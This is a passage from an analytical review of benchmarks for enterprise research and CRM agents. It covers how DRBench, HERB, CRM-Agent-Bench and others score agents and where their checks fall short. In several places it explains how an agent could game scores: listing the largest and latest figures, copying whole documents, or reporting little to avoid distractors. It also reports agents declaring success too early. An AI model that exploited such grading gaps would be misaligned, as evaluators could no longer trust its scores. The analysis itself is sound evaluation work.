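| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 63.1% | 52.4% | $2.14 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in all three runs and cost about three cents per task, compared with 34 cents for Claude Opus 5. The top eight systems were within three points of each other in the first run, so cost may matter more to a buyer than rank. The rankings don't include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude Fable.

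Every system scored lowest on customer support, where the average was 56%, compared with 90% for customer onboarding. A company that wants an agent for its support desk should therefore expect performance well below the overall score.

These results are for one harness and a low reasoning setting. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) reports higher scores on what appears to be an earlier version of the benchmark, with 97 tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 91% of those, about ten percentage points more than on the larger set.

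Banerjee and colleagues tested their simulated user far more thoroughly than CRMArena-Pro did. They ran six systems three times with GPT-6 Luna as the user and three times with Claude Haiku 5.5. Average scores changed by two points or less, so the choice of simulated user seems to matter little for the overall score. Results on individual tasks differed between the two simulated users in 7% to 14% of comparisons, but they also differed in 5% to 10% of comparisons between runs with the same simulated user.

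Simulated users can still derail a conversation. In an earlier run, a user who only wanted to know the status of an order invented a PIN. The agent, Grok 4.6, tried the PIN 18 times and ran out of time, although it had already found that the order had arrived.

The model judge also agreed closely with human raters. Two people rated each of 108 replies and agreed with each other on 96. The judge gave the same verdict on 92 of those and was stricter than the people on the other four.

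### What the newer checks still miss

Only 200 of the 555 tasks include a check on the state of the records, and these checks cover only the fields that the builders listed. In an audit, a person examined 16 runs without knowing how the program had graded them, and rejected two that the program had accepted. In one, the agent charged a customer $55 a third time after the customer had asked only for a receipt. In the other, which the builders had constructed as a test, an extra transfer of $1 changed balances that no check covered. The builders chose the 16 runs deliberately, so the audit doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that an agent can pass after making a mistake that a customer would notice.

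The tasks also come from Salesforce's own applications and published examples. Practitioners helped develop and review the original applications, but no independent group of experts has reviewed all 555 tasks. The new benchmark runs on simulated records instead of a live Salesforce system, so outsiders can repeat the tests more easily, but it loses some of the realism that CRMArena-Pro gets from the real product.

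CRM-Agent-Bench and CRMArena-Pro test different kinds of work, so the rise from 35% in CRMArena-Pro's dialogues to 84% on CRM-Agent-Bench doesn't measure progress. CRM-Agent-Bench's tasks are mostly short transactions. The 529 tasks that require specific actions need fewer than two each on average, and the agent usually knows which customer or order is involved. CRMArena-Pro's agents don't change any records, but they have to search tens of thousands of emails, calls and orders to find the relevant ones. The answer is still usually a single ID or label, and the agent doesn't have to decide which findings matter or explain how they fit together.

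## DRBench and research reports from company files and the web

In DRBench, the agent has to write a report instead of replying with an ID. The benchmark has 100 questions in ten domains, including sales, compliance and cybersecurity, and the reports should together contain 1,093 insights. *DRBench* dates from 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The questions concern three invented companies: Lee's Market, a regional supermarket chain; MediConn Solutions, an online medical consultation provider; and Elexion Automotive, an electric car maker. A task typically has 3 to 16 supporting files, spread across two to four applications for chat, email and file storage. The files average about five paragraphs, and a person could read the relevant ones fairly quickly, so it is debatable whether these tasks count as long.

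The tasks vary a lot in size. One supermarket question about chatbots has 16 relevant findings in the company's files, while three questions about AI in Elexion's cars have one each.

### How the builders made a task

Creating each task took five stages. Language models drafted the material, and people reviewed it. One of the easier questions is how Lee's Market can use FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing high-risk foods, to improve food safety and customer trust.

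1. **Company and user.** A model wrote a profile of the company, with annual revenue of $500 million to $600 million, and of the person asking, a regulatory affairs manager.
2. **Web source.** The builders searched for dated articles and industry reports whose content was unlikely to change, and annotators chose one. For this task it was an article in the trade publication *Grocery Dive* about how grocers were preparing for the rule. A model extracted findings from it.
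3. **Question.** A model proposed several questions, and annotators selected and edited one that the article could answer only in part.
4. **Company findings.** A model invented facts about Lee's Market that would help answer the question, as well as distractors that would not.
5. **Files.** A model wrote documents, emails and chats around these facts.

The result was a list of six expected findings, three from the web and three from the company:

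| Source | Expected finding |
|---|---|
| Web | US grocers are preparing to trace high-risk foods by lot code by January 2026, and regard this as a step toward modernising their operations |
| Web | Knowing the expiry date of each lot lets shops discount food in time, which reduces waste |
| Web | Regional grocers such as Lunds & Byerlys and Raley's expect better tracing to increase customer trust |
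| Company | Lee's Market tracked 250 high-risk products in the third quarter of 2024, affecting 30% of its inventory |
| Company | It reduced food waste by 8% in the second quarter of 2024, saving $1.2 million |
| Company | 85% of its suppliers of high-risk food comply with the rule, "totaling 270 vendors" |

To hide a fact in a file, the model wrote an outline, then put the fact in one section and filled the others with realistic material that didn't help answer the question. In a PDF, the fact is reworded and appears in a single paragraph of four or five sentences. The figure for food waste is in a PDF about regulatory compliance, and the figure for suppliers is in an email in the manager's Sent folder. The model planted the task's seven distractors in the same way.

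### Patterns in the planted facts

This method gives the builders a complete record of where each relevant fact is, which real company files would not. It also avoids publishing anybody's private data. *DRACO* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, lists DRBench among the tests with synthetic tasks.

But the method leaves patterns that an agent could exploit. The instructions for inventing company findings required each one to contain a number and be no longer than 12 words. For spreadsheets, the model had to make the planted row stand out by giving it the largest value and the most recent date. An agent that listed the latest and largest figures in every file would do fairly well. In a real company, the important evidence might be a slow decline across twelve monthly reports, none of which looks unusual.

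DRBench's own agent, which produced most of the published results, is instructed to lead with numbers and to extract all percentages, costs and performance figures. These instructions suit DRBench's scoring, so another agent could write an equally useful report with fewer figures and get a lower score.

The distractors are probably too easy to recognise. The instructions for writing them asked for facts from a different area of the business, such as staffing figures when the question was about prices. For the chatbot question, *DRBench* plots the 16 planted insights and 33 distractors by similarity of meaning, and the distractors lie farther from the question. The builders take this as confirmation that the insights are relevant, but it also suggests that an agent can reject most distractors by topic alone. An outdated figure on the right topic, such as a food safety figure two years out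 of date, would be a harder test.

Five experts reviewed the original 15 tasks and approved them in 72 of 75 votes. They considered whether each question fitted its web source, the company and the list of insights. They did not have to judge whether those insights were the most important facts for the decision. The published list of 100 tasks includes the same question twice, about how Lee's Market should measure its gains among shoppers switching to discounters.

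### The four scores

ServiceNow's *DrBench Enterprise Research Benchmark*, the code for running the test, expects an agent to return the full text of its report and a list of claims with citations. If a report comes as ordinary prose, a language model can split it into such a list. GPT-4o then acts as the judge for four scores:

- **Insight recall** is the share of expected insights that appear among the agent's first *k* findings, where *k* is the number of expected insights plus five. Each expected insight counts as found or not found.
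- **Factuality** is the share of the agent's findings that their cited sources support. A finding with no citation, or with a citation to a source that doesn't exist, counts as unfactual. For the others, a program retrieves the five most relevant passages from the cited source, and the judge decides whether they support the claim.
- **Distractor avoidance** is one minus the share of planted distractors that appear in the report.
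- **Report quality** is the average of six ratings from 1 to 10, converted to a percentage. They cover depth of analysis, relevance to the question, suitability for the person asking, coherence and concision, absence of contradictions, and completeness.

The food-safety question has six expected insights, so *k* is 11. Suppose an agent submits 15 findings. If the first 11 include two of the expected insights, insight recall is 33%. If the cited sources support 12 of the 15 findings, factuality is 80%. If one of the seven distractors appears, distractor avoidance is 86%.

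DRBench's factuality metric measures whether the cited sources support a report's claims, rather than whether the claims are true. It therefore fails correct statements that have no citation and passes wrong ones that repeat an error in the cited document. Irrelevant facts also pass if they are properly cited.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one of them is low. With GPT-5 as its model, the builders' agent scored 36.52% for recall, 72.11% for factuality, 93.22% for distractor avoidance and 93.41% for quality:

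4 / (1/36.52 + 1/72.11 + 1/93.22 + 1/93.41) = 63.81

The ordinary average of the four scores would be 73.8. The harmonic mean is lower, but it still makes the agent look better at research than its recall suggests, because distractor avoidance and quality are close to their maximum for almost every model. The harmonic mean of recall and factuality alone would be 48.5. Scores of 100% for distractor avoidance and quality would have raised the agent's overall score by only 1.5 points, whereas ten more points of recall would have added 6.6.

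An earlier table of results on five retail tasks incorrectly lists GPT-5's harmonic mean as 79.80. The four scores beside it have a harmonic mean of 66.01.

### Results with the builders' agent

DRBench's own agent can start with a planning step that breaks the question into smaller ones. It then works in rounds, searching the applications or the web, storing what it finds in a searchable database, and looking for gaps. After at most 15 rounds in the main tests, it writes the report from the database. The table shows scores on the full benchmark without the planning step.

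| Model | Insight recall | Factuality | Distractor avoidance | Report quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 72.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 63.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.8% | 63.2% | 95.4% | 86.9% | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.6% | 68.4% | 94.9% | 84.1% | 49.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.4% | 54.1% | 94.9% | 81.2% | 46.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 26.1% | 94.8% | 80.9% | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 61.4% | 95.9% | 89.9% | 40.2 |
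| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.1% | 69.3% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9% | 42.2% | 95.8% | 81.1% | 30.6 |

GPT-5 found more than twice as many of the expected insights as GPT-4o. In an earlier comparison of planning methods on the original 15 tasks, GPT-4o's recall, the share of expected insights it found, was 17% to 21%. Llama-3.1-405B had one of the lowest recall scores but the second-highest factuality, so the sources it cited supported its findings well, but most of those findings weren't among the expected insights.

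More detailed planning had mixed effects. With a detailed research plan, GPT-5's recall rose by one point to 37.5%, but its factuality fell by almost ten points. DeepSeek-V3.1's recall rose more, from 22.6% to 28.2%, and its factuality fell by only about one point.

Giving the agent more rounds did not help either. On the five retail tasks, GPT-5 without a plan scored 39.5% for recall with 15 rounds, 28.8% with 30 and 37.1% with 50. *DRBench* suggests that extra exploration adds noise and distracts the agent from the important findings. The rule about the first *k* findings could also lower recall, because a longer search may produce a longer list, with some expected insights too far down to count. But some of the variation is probably chance. GPT-5 with a detailed plan and 15 rounds has two sets of results on these tasks, apparently with the same settings, and they differ by almost five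 points (39.6% and 44.4%).

DRBench also tested an agent that could use only a browser. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 and had 50 steps to look through the applications, visit websites and write its report. Its recall was 1.11% and its factuality 6.67%. In most runs it ended up clicking repeatedly on irrelevant files or windows. An agent of the same design with GPT-4o had completed 45.5% of the tasks in WorkArena, so skill at filling in forms in one familiar product helped little with a set of unfamiliar ones. The DRBench result is probably out of date, because the leading models have since become far better at using a screen and now score over 80% on OSWorld.

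### Reaching the files and finding the facts

A low recall score could mean that an agent never got to the right file, or that it read the file and left out the fact. To separate these explanations, DRBench tests agents in two settings, one where they must retrieve the files through the applications and one where all of a task's files are in a local folder. The table shows recall on the five retail tasks in an earlier version of this comparison.

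| Agent | Through the applications | From a folder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 with a detailed plan | 39.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with a detailed plan | 30.3% | 36.5% |

With the folder, GPT-5's recall rose by only about three points, and the model still missed almost 60% of the expected insights, so reaching the files was a small part of its difficulty. The comparison covered only five tasks, so the true effect could be a few points larger or close to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1, the weaker model, gained six to ten points, so the applications were a greater obstacle for it.

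The folder had a larger effect on GPT-5's citations. Factuality rose from 74.5% to 82.4% without a plan and from 65.2% to 83.9% with one. This may be because a file in a folder is easier to cite correctly than a message in a chat channel, but DRBench did not test this explanation.

Commercial research agents did not do much better when they received the files directly. OpenAI Deep Research, using GPT-5, had a recall of 44.8%. It had no applications to search, so navigation can't explain why it missed more than half of the list.

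### The missing web findings

In a breakdown of recall by source, none of the nine models found any of the expected web findings. GPT-5 found 59.7% of the expected company findings, and the other eight models found between 18.2% and 47.2%.

This changes the meaning of the overall recall score. On the food-safety question, an agent that found all three company facts and nothing from the web would score 50%. Judging by the published scores, each of the five retail tasks has three web findings on its list. Since each task counts equally, web findings make up about 34% of the total, so an agent that missed them all could score at most about 66%.

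With a detailed plan, GPT-5 had a recall score of 39.6% on these tasks. Of the 60 points it lost, about 34 were for web findings it missed and 26 for company findings. So it was much better at searching company files than its recall score suggests, and much worse at finding the web information the builders wanted.

These models may be able to search the web and still miss the expected findings, because those findings come from a single article that the annotators chose, and the judge requires their details. An agent that consulted the regulator's own guidance could explain the food-tracing rule more accurately than a trade publication and still not mention what Lunds & Byerlys thought of it. If a regulator later changed a date such as the January 2026 deadline, an agent with current information would also contradict the stored answer, even though the article had stayed the same.

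The agent's design may also have contributed. All nine models in the breakdown ran inside the builders' agent, which prioritizes searches of company sources over web searches. Its report-writing prompt also instructs it to base the analysis mainly on internal documents and use the web for context. These instructions are sensible for a company, but they make three facts from a web article less likely to be among the first findings.

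*DRBench* presents the breakdown as a result for the full benchmark, but the figures are identical to those in an earlier version of the paper, whose experiments covered far fewer tasks. The zeros may therefore come from only a few articles.

DRBench's main innovation was to require both public and private sources. No model in the breakdown produced any of the expected web findings, so the scores are very weak evidence of how well agents combine the two. An agent could have read useful web pages and connected them with the company's figures without raising its recall score.

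### What the scores reward

An agent that reports nothing gets a perfect score for distractor avoidance. In the results above, GPT-4o-mini avoided slightly more distractors than GPT-5 (95.8% against 93.2%), probably because it reported less of everything. The harmonic mean gives an agent that reports nothing an overall score of zero, because its recall is zero. However, a difference of two or three points in distractor avoidance is still uninformative.

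The results on the food-safety question also cast doubt on one of the distractors. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini and several other models scored exactly 85.7% in all three runs of at least one configuration, so they reported one of the seven distractors in each run. No model averaged lower. These models may all have reported the same distractor, a fact close enough to food safety that a reasonable analyst would include it. This was also one of three tasks that an expert reviewer voted against, for what the builders describe as minor problems with specificity or distractor difficulty.

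The judge that scores report quality sees the question, a description of the person asking and the report, but not the company's files. It can tell whether a report is well organised and relevant, but it has to rate completeness without knowing what the agent overlooked. GPT-5 found more than twice as many of the expected insights as GPT-4o, but its reports scored only slightly higher for quality, at 93.4% compared with 89.9%.

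The quality score can identify a failed report, since the browser-only agent scored only 33%. But among reports that read well, it does little to show which ones contain the facts.

Insight recall is more informative, but the judge scores it strictly. In one task, an expected insight was the share of Lee's Market transactions linked to loyalty accounts in the second quarter of 2024. Llama-3.1-405B reported the correct share, 85%, and explained why it mattered for marketing, but omitted the date and got no credit. GPT-5 gave the same figure with the date and got full credit.

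This strictness is defensible because the share will change, and a manager who quotes an old figure as current could make a poor decision. But giving no credit treats the undated figure the same as a failure to open the file. Partial credit would make the gap between the two models smaller.

Useful findings outside the fixed list also get no credit. Suppose the 270 vendors in the food-safety task are the suppliers that comply with the rule. If they make up 85% of the total, about 48 others do not comply. A regulatory affairs manager would probably want to know who those 48 are and what they supply. An agent that found this in the files would get no extra recall, and the finding would take up one of its 11 places.

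Conversely, an agent could copy out the six expected facts, recommend nothing and get 100% for recall. The quality judge might lower its rating for analysis, but as the calculation above shows, changes in quality have little effect on the overall score when it is already high.

### The case for the cutoff

DRBench limits the number of findings because, in early experiments without a limit, several agents achieved almost 100% recall by copying whole documents into their reports. A manager who received such a report would still have to do the research. The limit is the number of expected insights plus five, so that an agent can include some relevant findings that the benchmark's builders had not thought of.

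The DRBench paper also acknowledges that the benchmark cannot reward an agent for a useful finding that isn't on its list, because it would be too subjective to have a program judge whether the finding was useful. This is a fair concern, since two managers could easily disagree about whether the 48 suppliers matter more than the reduction in food waste.

Because of the cutoff, the order of the findings still affects recall. On the loyalty-account task, GPT-5 made 20 claims in one report. The task has seven expected insights, four from the company and three from the web, so the judge would have considered only the first 12 claims for recall. The factuality score covered all 20. If an expected insight was in 15th place, the agent got credit for citing it properly but not for finding it. Putting the most important findings first is good practice in a business report, but on DRBench an agent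 can do that only by guessing which ones the builders considered important.

### How far to trust the judge

DRBench compared the judge's decisions on 264 findings with human decisions, and the two agreed on 91.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree, was 0.683.

The kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most findings don't match, and it is easy to agree that a fact is absent. Together, the two figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 73%, which would result if the people and the judge each accepted about 16% of the findings, or 43 of the 264. They would then both have accepted about 32 of the same findings, so a person would have rejected roughly a quarter of the findings that the judge accepted.

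This matters less for averages than for individual reports. If the judge is too generous about as often as it is too strict, the errors mostly cancel out across 100 tasks. If all 23 disagreements erred in the same direction, recall in this sample would be off by almost nine points. Even that would not explain GPT-5's 20-point lead over GPT-4o, especially since the same judge graded both. But such errors could easily affect the ranking of Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, which are within half a point of each other.

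Two other checks support the judge's consistency. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge changed recall by less than one point for each of the five models tested and did not change their order. Quality ratings changed by about two points. The builders also reworded expected insights in ten reports and graded them again over four runs. They call the resulting variance of 0.0017 extremely low. If they measured recall on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about four percentage points, which is small but larger than some of the differences between models.

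Both judges worked from the same strict instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the instructions are right. An earlier study with five human annotators has a similar limitation. For each expected insight in 11 tasks, the annotators compared the closest match from GPT-5 with the closest match from Llama-3.1-405B. They usually rated both as bad because neither matched the insight, but when they preferred one, they chose GPT-5 61.1% of the time. This confirms that people also prefer the model with the higher recall when they look only at the expected insights. The comparison left out the agents' other findings, so the annotators could not say whether those were useful.

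### DRBench scores and newer models

The scores above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 was the strongest of them. Models have since improved a great deal on other office tasks, so a current agent would probably find more of the company facts. It is less clear that the agent would find more of the web facts, because a better researcher might still choose a different article.

Despite its name, *DRBench Pro* (2026) is a different test from DRBench, and its best agent's score of 57.04% is not a newer DRBench score. DRBench Pro has 144 research questions based on Wikipedia and no company files. Its 44,102 grading criteria are generated from the links between topics and work out to about 306 per question, compared with an average of 11 expected insights in DRBench. The overall score is the geometric mean of breadth (how many of the main research directions a report covers)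 and depth (how far it follows each one).

A longer list of criteria makes it less likely that a good finding earns no credit, and DRBench could use one too. This would be harder with invented company files, because someone would first have to write enough connected facts to fill the list. Wikipedia already contains such facts, but a model may have learned them in training, whereas it has to search the files to find how many suppliers at Lee's Market are compliant.

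## What is missing for long research over private data

DRBench asks for a research report, but its files are few and short, and its judge counts facts instead of assessing a decision. OSWorld 2.0 has long tasks, but they usually end in a form or a file. None of the benchmarks so far tests the work an analyst does when a manager asks a difficult question and the answer is somewhere in the company's records. A test of that ability would have to meet six conditions:

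1. The relevant sources are many, and the request does not name them.
2. Some of them conflict, are out of date or are closed to the agent.
3. Later findings depend on earlier ones.
4. The agent has to notice when something important is absent.
5. The result is a reasoned conclusion that somebody can use to make a decision.
6. The work takes a skilled person many hours.

An outsider can check each condition by reading the task and its files and timing a person who does the work. The first condition resembles what *Work Agents*, a survey of such systems (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), calls work openness, the extent to which an agent must discover the relevant information and rules for itself.

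### One decision that needs all six

Suppose the packaging supplier offers to renew its contract. The offer would save the company €60,000 a year compared with the nearest rival, which always delivers on time. In a report, the warehouse estimates that the supplier's late deliveries cost €40,000 a year, so renewing looks worthwhile. But the finance department later corrects this to €90,000 in an email, because the warehouse had left out overtime pay. Renewing would then cost the company €30,000 a year more than switching, unless the supplier has to pay compensation.

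The contract refers to an amendment about compensation. The shared files contain only an unsigned draft, and any signed copy would be in a legal folder that the agent can't open. A good analyst would advise the manager not to sign until the legal department confirms whether the amendment is in force.

An agent could pass a separate test of each skill and still get this wrong. If it received the warehouse report and the email together, it would see that the later figure replaces the earlier one. If someone asked whether the folder contained a signed amendment, it would correctly say no. If it had all the facts, it would write a sensible recommendation. But in the full task, it might find the warehouse report, conclude that it had the cost, and stop searching. It would then see no conflict to resolve and no reason to look for an amendment, and would recommend renewing. The manager would probably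 not notice the mistake, because the agent's report would be well written and cite a real document.

The separate tests are easier because each one supplies something that the agent would otherwise have to find. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of five skills: finding sources, resolving conflicts, following a chain of findings, noticing gaps and drawing a conclusion. If these successes were independent, it would succeed at all five 59% of the time (0.9^5). The real figure could be lower, because in the full task the agent has to reason from its own earlier findings, including any mistakes.

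### How the five benchmarks compare

The table shows how far each benchmark meets the six conditions.

| Condition | WorkArena++ | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | CRMArena-Pro | DRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sources, not named in advance | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Conflicting, outdated or restricted sources | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Later findings depend on earlier ones | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
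| Agent must notice what is absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reasoned conclusion for a decision | No | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Many hours of skilled work | No | No | Partly | No | No |

Some of these ratings are debatable. A person could read the few short files of a typical DRBench task in well under a day, although DRBench describes its tasks as long-horizon and its agent may well take many steps. The agent can also find the planted facts in any order, because none is needed to find another. DRBench gets "partly" for its conclusion because it asks an open business question and rates the analysis, but has no standard for whether the advice is right.

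CRMArena-Pro's tens of thousands of records are all in one system, and the agent searches them with two tools, though the volume of records could justify a "yes" for the number of sources. Its confidentiality questions test what the agent tells a customer. They don't count as restricted sources, because the agent can read everything.

Three benchmarks are rated "partly" for absence because they include impossible requests or questions whose right answer is "None". In those cases, the agent looks for one named thing and reports that it isn't there. But in the supplier example, nobody mentions the amendment, so the agent has to work out that it should exist.

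OSWorld 2.0 is the only benchmark that meets every condition to some extent, but it rarely meets them all in the same task. For example, at most six of its 108 tasks involve both new messages and a question to the user. Its median task takes 1.6 hours, which is short for an investigation, though long for a benchmark.

### Searching a whole company's records

HERB, a Salesforce benchmark, tests the search part of this work on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's invented software company, which has 530 employees and 30 products. The company's 39,190 records include 33,632 chat messages, 400 documents, 321 meeting transcripts and 3,562 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code.

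Experts wrote 41 question templates for HERB, and language models then generated the conversations and files that contain the evidence. One question asks which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product. The agent has to collect the bugs that people mention in chats and meetings, remove those that a pull request has fixed, match the rest to customers and count them. HERB has 815 questions of this kind and another 699 that have no answer in the records.

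The best agent, which used GPT-4o, scored 33.0 out of 100. Choubey and colleagues then made the search progressively easier, and the results help explain the low score. The table shows average scores on the answerable questions.

| What the model had to work with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tools for the whole company | 25.4 | 19.0 | 33.0 |
| Search tools for the right product's records | 41.9 | 34.8 | 43.4 |
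| All of that product's records at once | 76.6 | 58.7 | 38.8 |
| Only the relevant evidence | 85.8 | 76.9 | 61.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer most of the questions when given the evidence, but it scored only 25.4 when it had to find the evidence itself. Testing its reasoning separately would have greatly overstated its ability to do this work. GPT-4o did worse when given all of a product's records than when given search tools, so it apparently had trouble picking out the relevant facts from a long text.

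The agents' searches were also shallow. Choubey and colleagues reviewed 50 of GPT-4o's runs and found that it used more than two tools in only five of them. It tended to rely on the first result it retrieved.

The models also had trouble recognising when the records did not contain an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63.7% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-4o 23.0% and o4-mini 6.0%. But GPT-4o recognised 88.7% when it had no access to the records, because it had nothing to base an answer on. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent can notice gaps. For example, an agent can say with confidence that no signed amendment exists only after looking where one would be.

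Even when given only the relevant evidence, the models made mistakes that a colleague might not. They often assumed that people who were discussing a product's previous release had worked on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero on 50 reviewed questions despite having the evidence. Faulty reasoning caused 32 of these failures, and ignoring part of the evidence caused 16.

These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between the four conditions is more useful, and a developer could repeat it with any new model. However, HERB's tasks do not require a decision. Most of the answers are names, ID numbers or links, and HERB distinguishes this kind of deep search from deep research, which ends in a report.

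### Real documents that revise each other

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, tests agents on real documents. Its 133 questions cover the US Treasury Bulletin, published monthly or quarterly since 1939. The archive has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers, and the issues before 1996 are scans of paper copies.

The Treasury often revised a published figure months or years later, so two issues in this archive can give different values for the same statistic. Units change over the decades, and footnotes alter what a column means. These problems, which DRBench's generated files lack, can lead an agent to take the wrong number from a plausible table.

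Databricks tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leading models from three companies in early 2026. The models correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. With the whole archive, they averaged 34.1%, and none reached 50%.

Reading the pages was part of the difficulty. Converting the documents into structured text with Databricks' own tool raised scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms. Starting from 34.1%, that would be a gain of five or six percentage points, so most of the errors would remain. Databricks has a commercial interest in showing that its tool helps, but a gain of this size is believable for old scanned tables.

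Each question in *OfficeQA Pro* has one correct answer, which allows strict grading without experts but means the agent never has to advise anyone. Treasury staff checked and edited the bulletins before publication, whereas a company's evidence includes hurried emails, unfinished drafts and conversations that are hard to follow for anyone who missed the last meeting.

### Long chains of findings

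The benchmark with the longest chains, *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), uses the public web. Its 102 questions require an average of 12.1 intermediate conclusions, most of which depend on earlier ones. In one, the agent has to identify a phone in a picture, connect its titanium frame to a spy plane, trace the plane to a museum and then to the Smithsonian Institution, and finally read a word on a shirt in a government video. An agent that mistakes the phone for a Samsung bases its next steps on the wrong device.

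One of the benchmark's scores takes these dependencies into account. The agent gets credit for a conclusion only if it also stated all the conclusions leading up to it correctly:

*s*_j = *a*_j × (the product of *s*_k over all direct prerequisites *k*)

Here *a*_j is 1 if the agent stated conclusion *j* correctly and 0 otherwise. If a chain has four conclusions and the agent gets only the second one wrong, an ordinary checklist would give it 75%. The dependency-aware score would be 25%, because the third and fourth conclusions no longer have a sound basis.

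GPT-5.5 had the highest share of correct final answers, at 43.1%, but it gave both the correct answer and every intermediate conclusion for only 34.3% of the questions. The second figure may be slightly too low, because an agent could have established a fact without mentioning it. But a manager checking the reasoning would also have only what the agent wrote down.

Across 25 systems, agents missed 48.8% of the conclusions in the first third of the chains, 55.3% in the middle third and 69.3% in the last. Early mistakes may have spoiled the later work, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the later facts may also be harder to find.

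The results also show a weakness of testing with public sources, since a model can answer some questions without searching. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no web search, yet it answered 34.3% of the questions correctly. Its dependency-aware score was 70.1%, almost the same as the 70.3% for GPT-5.5, which could search. Gemini had only the question, the picture and its training, so it must have known or guessed many facts that an agent was supposed to research. This would not work with private records. Without access to HERB's files, GPT-4o scored zero on every type of question that asked for a specific person, customer or file.

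### Agents that stop too early

In the supplier example, the agent fails because it stops searching once it has a plausible figure. Salesforce researchers studied this problem in *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They built an agent that prepares sales staff for customer meetings. It searches the web, internal documents, customer records and company chats, then writes a report on matters such as the customer's goals, problems and existing suppliers.

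Before each research step, the agent writes down what it needs to find, and it continues until it has enough evidence. For example, to identify who makes decisions at the customer, it may list the relevant teams, key roles and reporting lines. The researchers compared reports produced with and without this rule. They graded each report on 124 questions that a salesperson might need to answer, and counted an answer as ready to use if it scored at least 4 out of 5.

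| Version of the agent | Answers ready to use | Tool calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.1% | 417 | 47 minutes |
| No rule about when to stop | 73.7% | 288 | 43 minutes |
| One step at a time, without a plan of which steps depend on which | 76.4% | 480 | 222 minutes |

Without the stopping rule, the agent made 31% fewer tool calls, finished only four minutes sooner, and left about ten more of the 124 questions without a usable answer. But the version that worked one step at a time made the most tool calls and still wrote worse reports than the full system. It carried all its earlier results into every new step, which may have made the important ones harder to use.

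This finding fits with results from HERB, where agents often accepted the first result, and OSWorld 2.0, where agents stopped or declared success too early in most of their runs. A stopping rule should therefore help in many settings, but the agent has to know what to require. In the supplier example, the warehouse report would satisfy the rule "find the yearly cost of late deliveries", so the agent would need a stricter rule, such as checking whether anyone has since corrected the figure.

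The size of the effect is less certain because the study covered only ten customers and all the reports followed the same template. The template also told the agent which subjects to cover, so the agent had less need to notice a missing one.

### Why nobody has closed the gap

The most obvious obstacle is confidentiality. A company can't publish the emails, contracts and customer records that would make a realistic test, because they contain other people's private information and its own commercial secrets. Removing names would not be enough if a reader could still identify a customer from the size and date of a deal, and removing more detail could destroy the connections the agent is supposed to find.

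A second problem is that a decision rarely has one correct answer. Two competent analysts might disagree about whether to renew the supplier's contract, perhaps because one gives more weight to the risk of changing suppliers. A grader could check whether both found the €90,000 figure, but to compare their advice, it would need a standard for good judgment.

Benchmark builders usually choose questions with a single answer. Choubey and colleagues reworded questions that had several plausible answers, and Guo and colleagues required answers to be short and unique. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but they exclude the ambiguity that makes an analyst's work difficult.

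Experts could grade open conclusions, as they do in some tests on commissioned work, but this is expensive. If ten systems each write 100 reports in each of three runs, and an expert needs half an hour per report, the grading would take 1,500 hours. The expert would also have to know the files well enough to notice what a report left out. That could mean doing the research first, which by the sixth condition takes many hours per task.

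### Generated companies

One remedy is to invent a company in enough detail that a program can calculate the answers. The most ambitious attempt is Era by Eon. Eon supplies generated companies to clients, so it has a commercial interest in showing that invented data can replace real data.

*Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) explains how the generator works. A user chooses the company's industry, size, type of customer and software, and sets a random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The generator then creates one master record of the company's employees, customers, deals, support tickets, calls and documents. Simulated versions of 66 business products each show part of this record. A sales call, for instance, appears with a transcript in the call-recording software and as a short entry in Salesforce. The same settings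 always produce the same company, so the simulated products agree without exchanging any data.

The answer key comes from the finished records. In Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, the builders describe several tests of the data and the key:

- **Consistency:** a program confirms that a customer who should appear in several systems is the same customer in all of them. Another check rejects any internal database whose shared names or values differ from the master record.
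- **Access:** a program checks that an agent can reach each fact through the simulated products. This caught a question that relied on an ID number that agents could not see.
- **Shortcuts:** deliberately careless programs try to answer the questions about internal databases, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. If one of them gets the right answer, the question is too easy to pass by accident.

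These tests address faults common in other benchmarks. For a question about failed jobs in Europe that nobody has deleted, the builders also add failed European jobs that someone did delete, so an agent that overlooks the deletion condition gets the wrong number.

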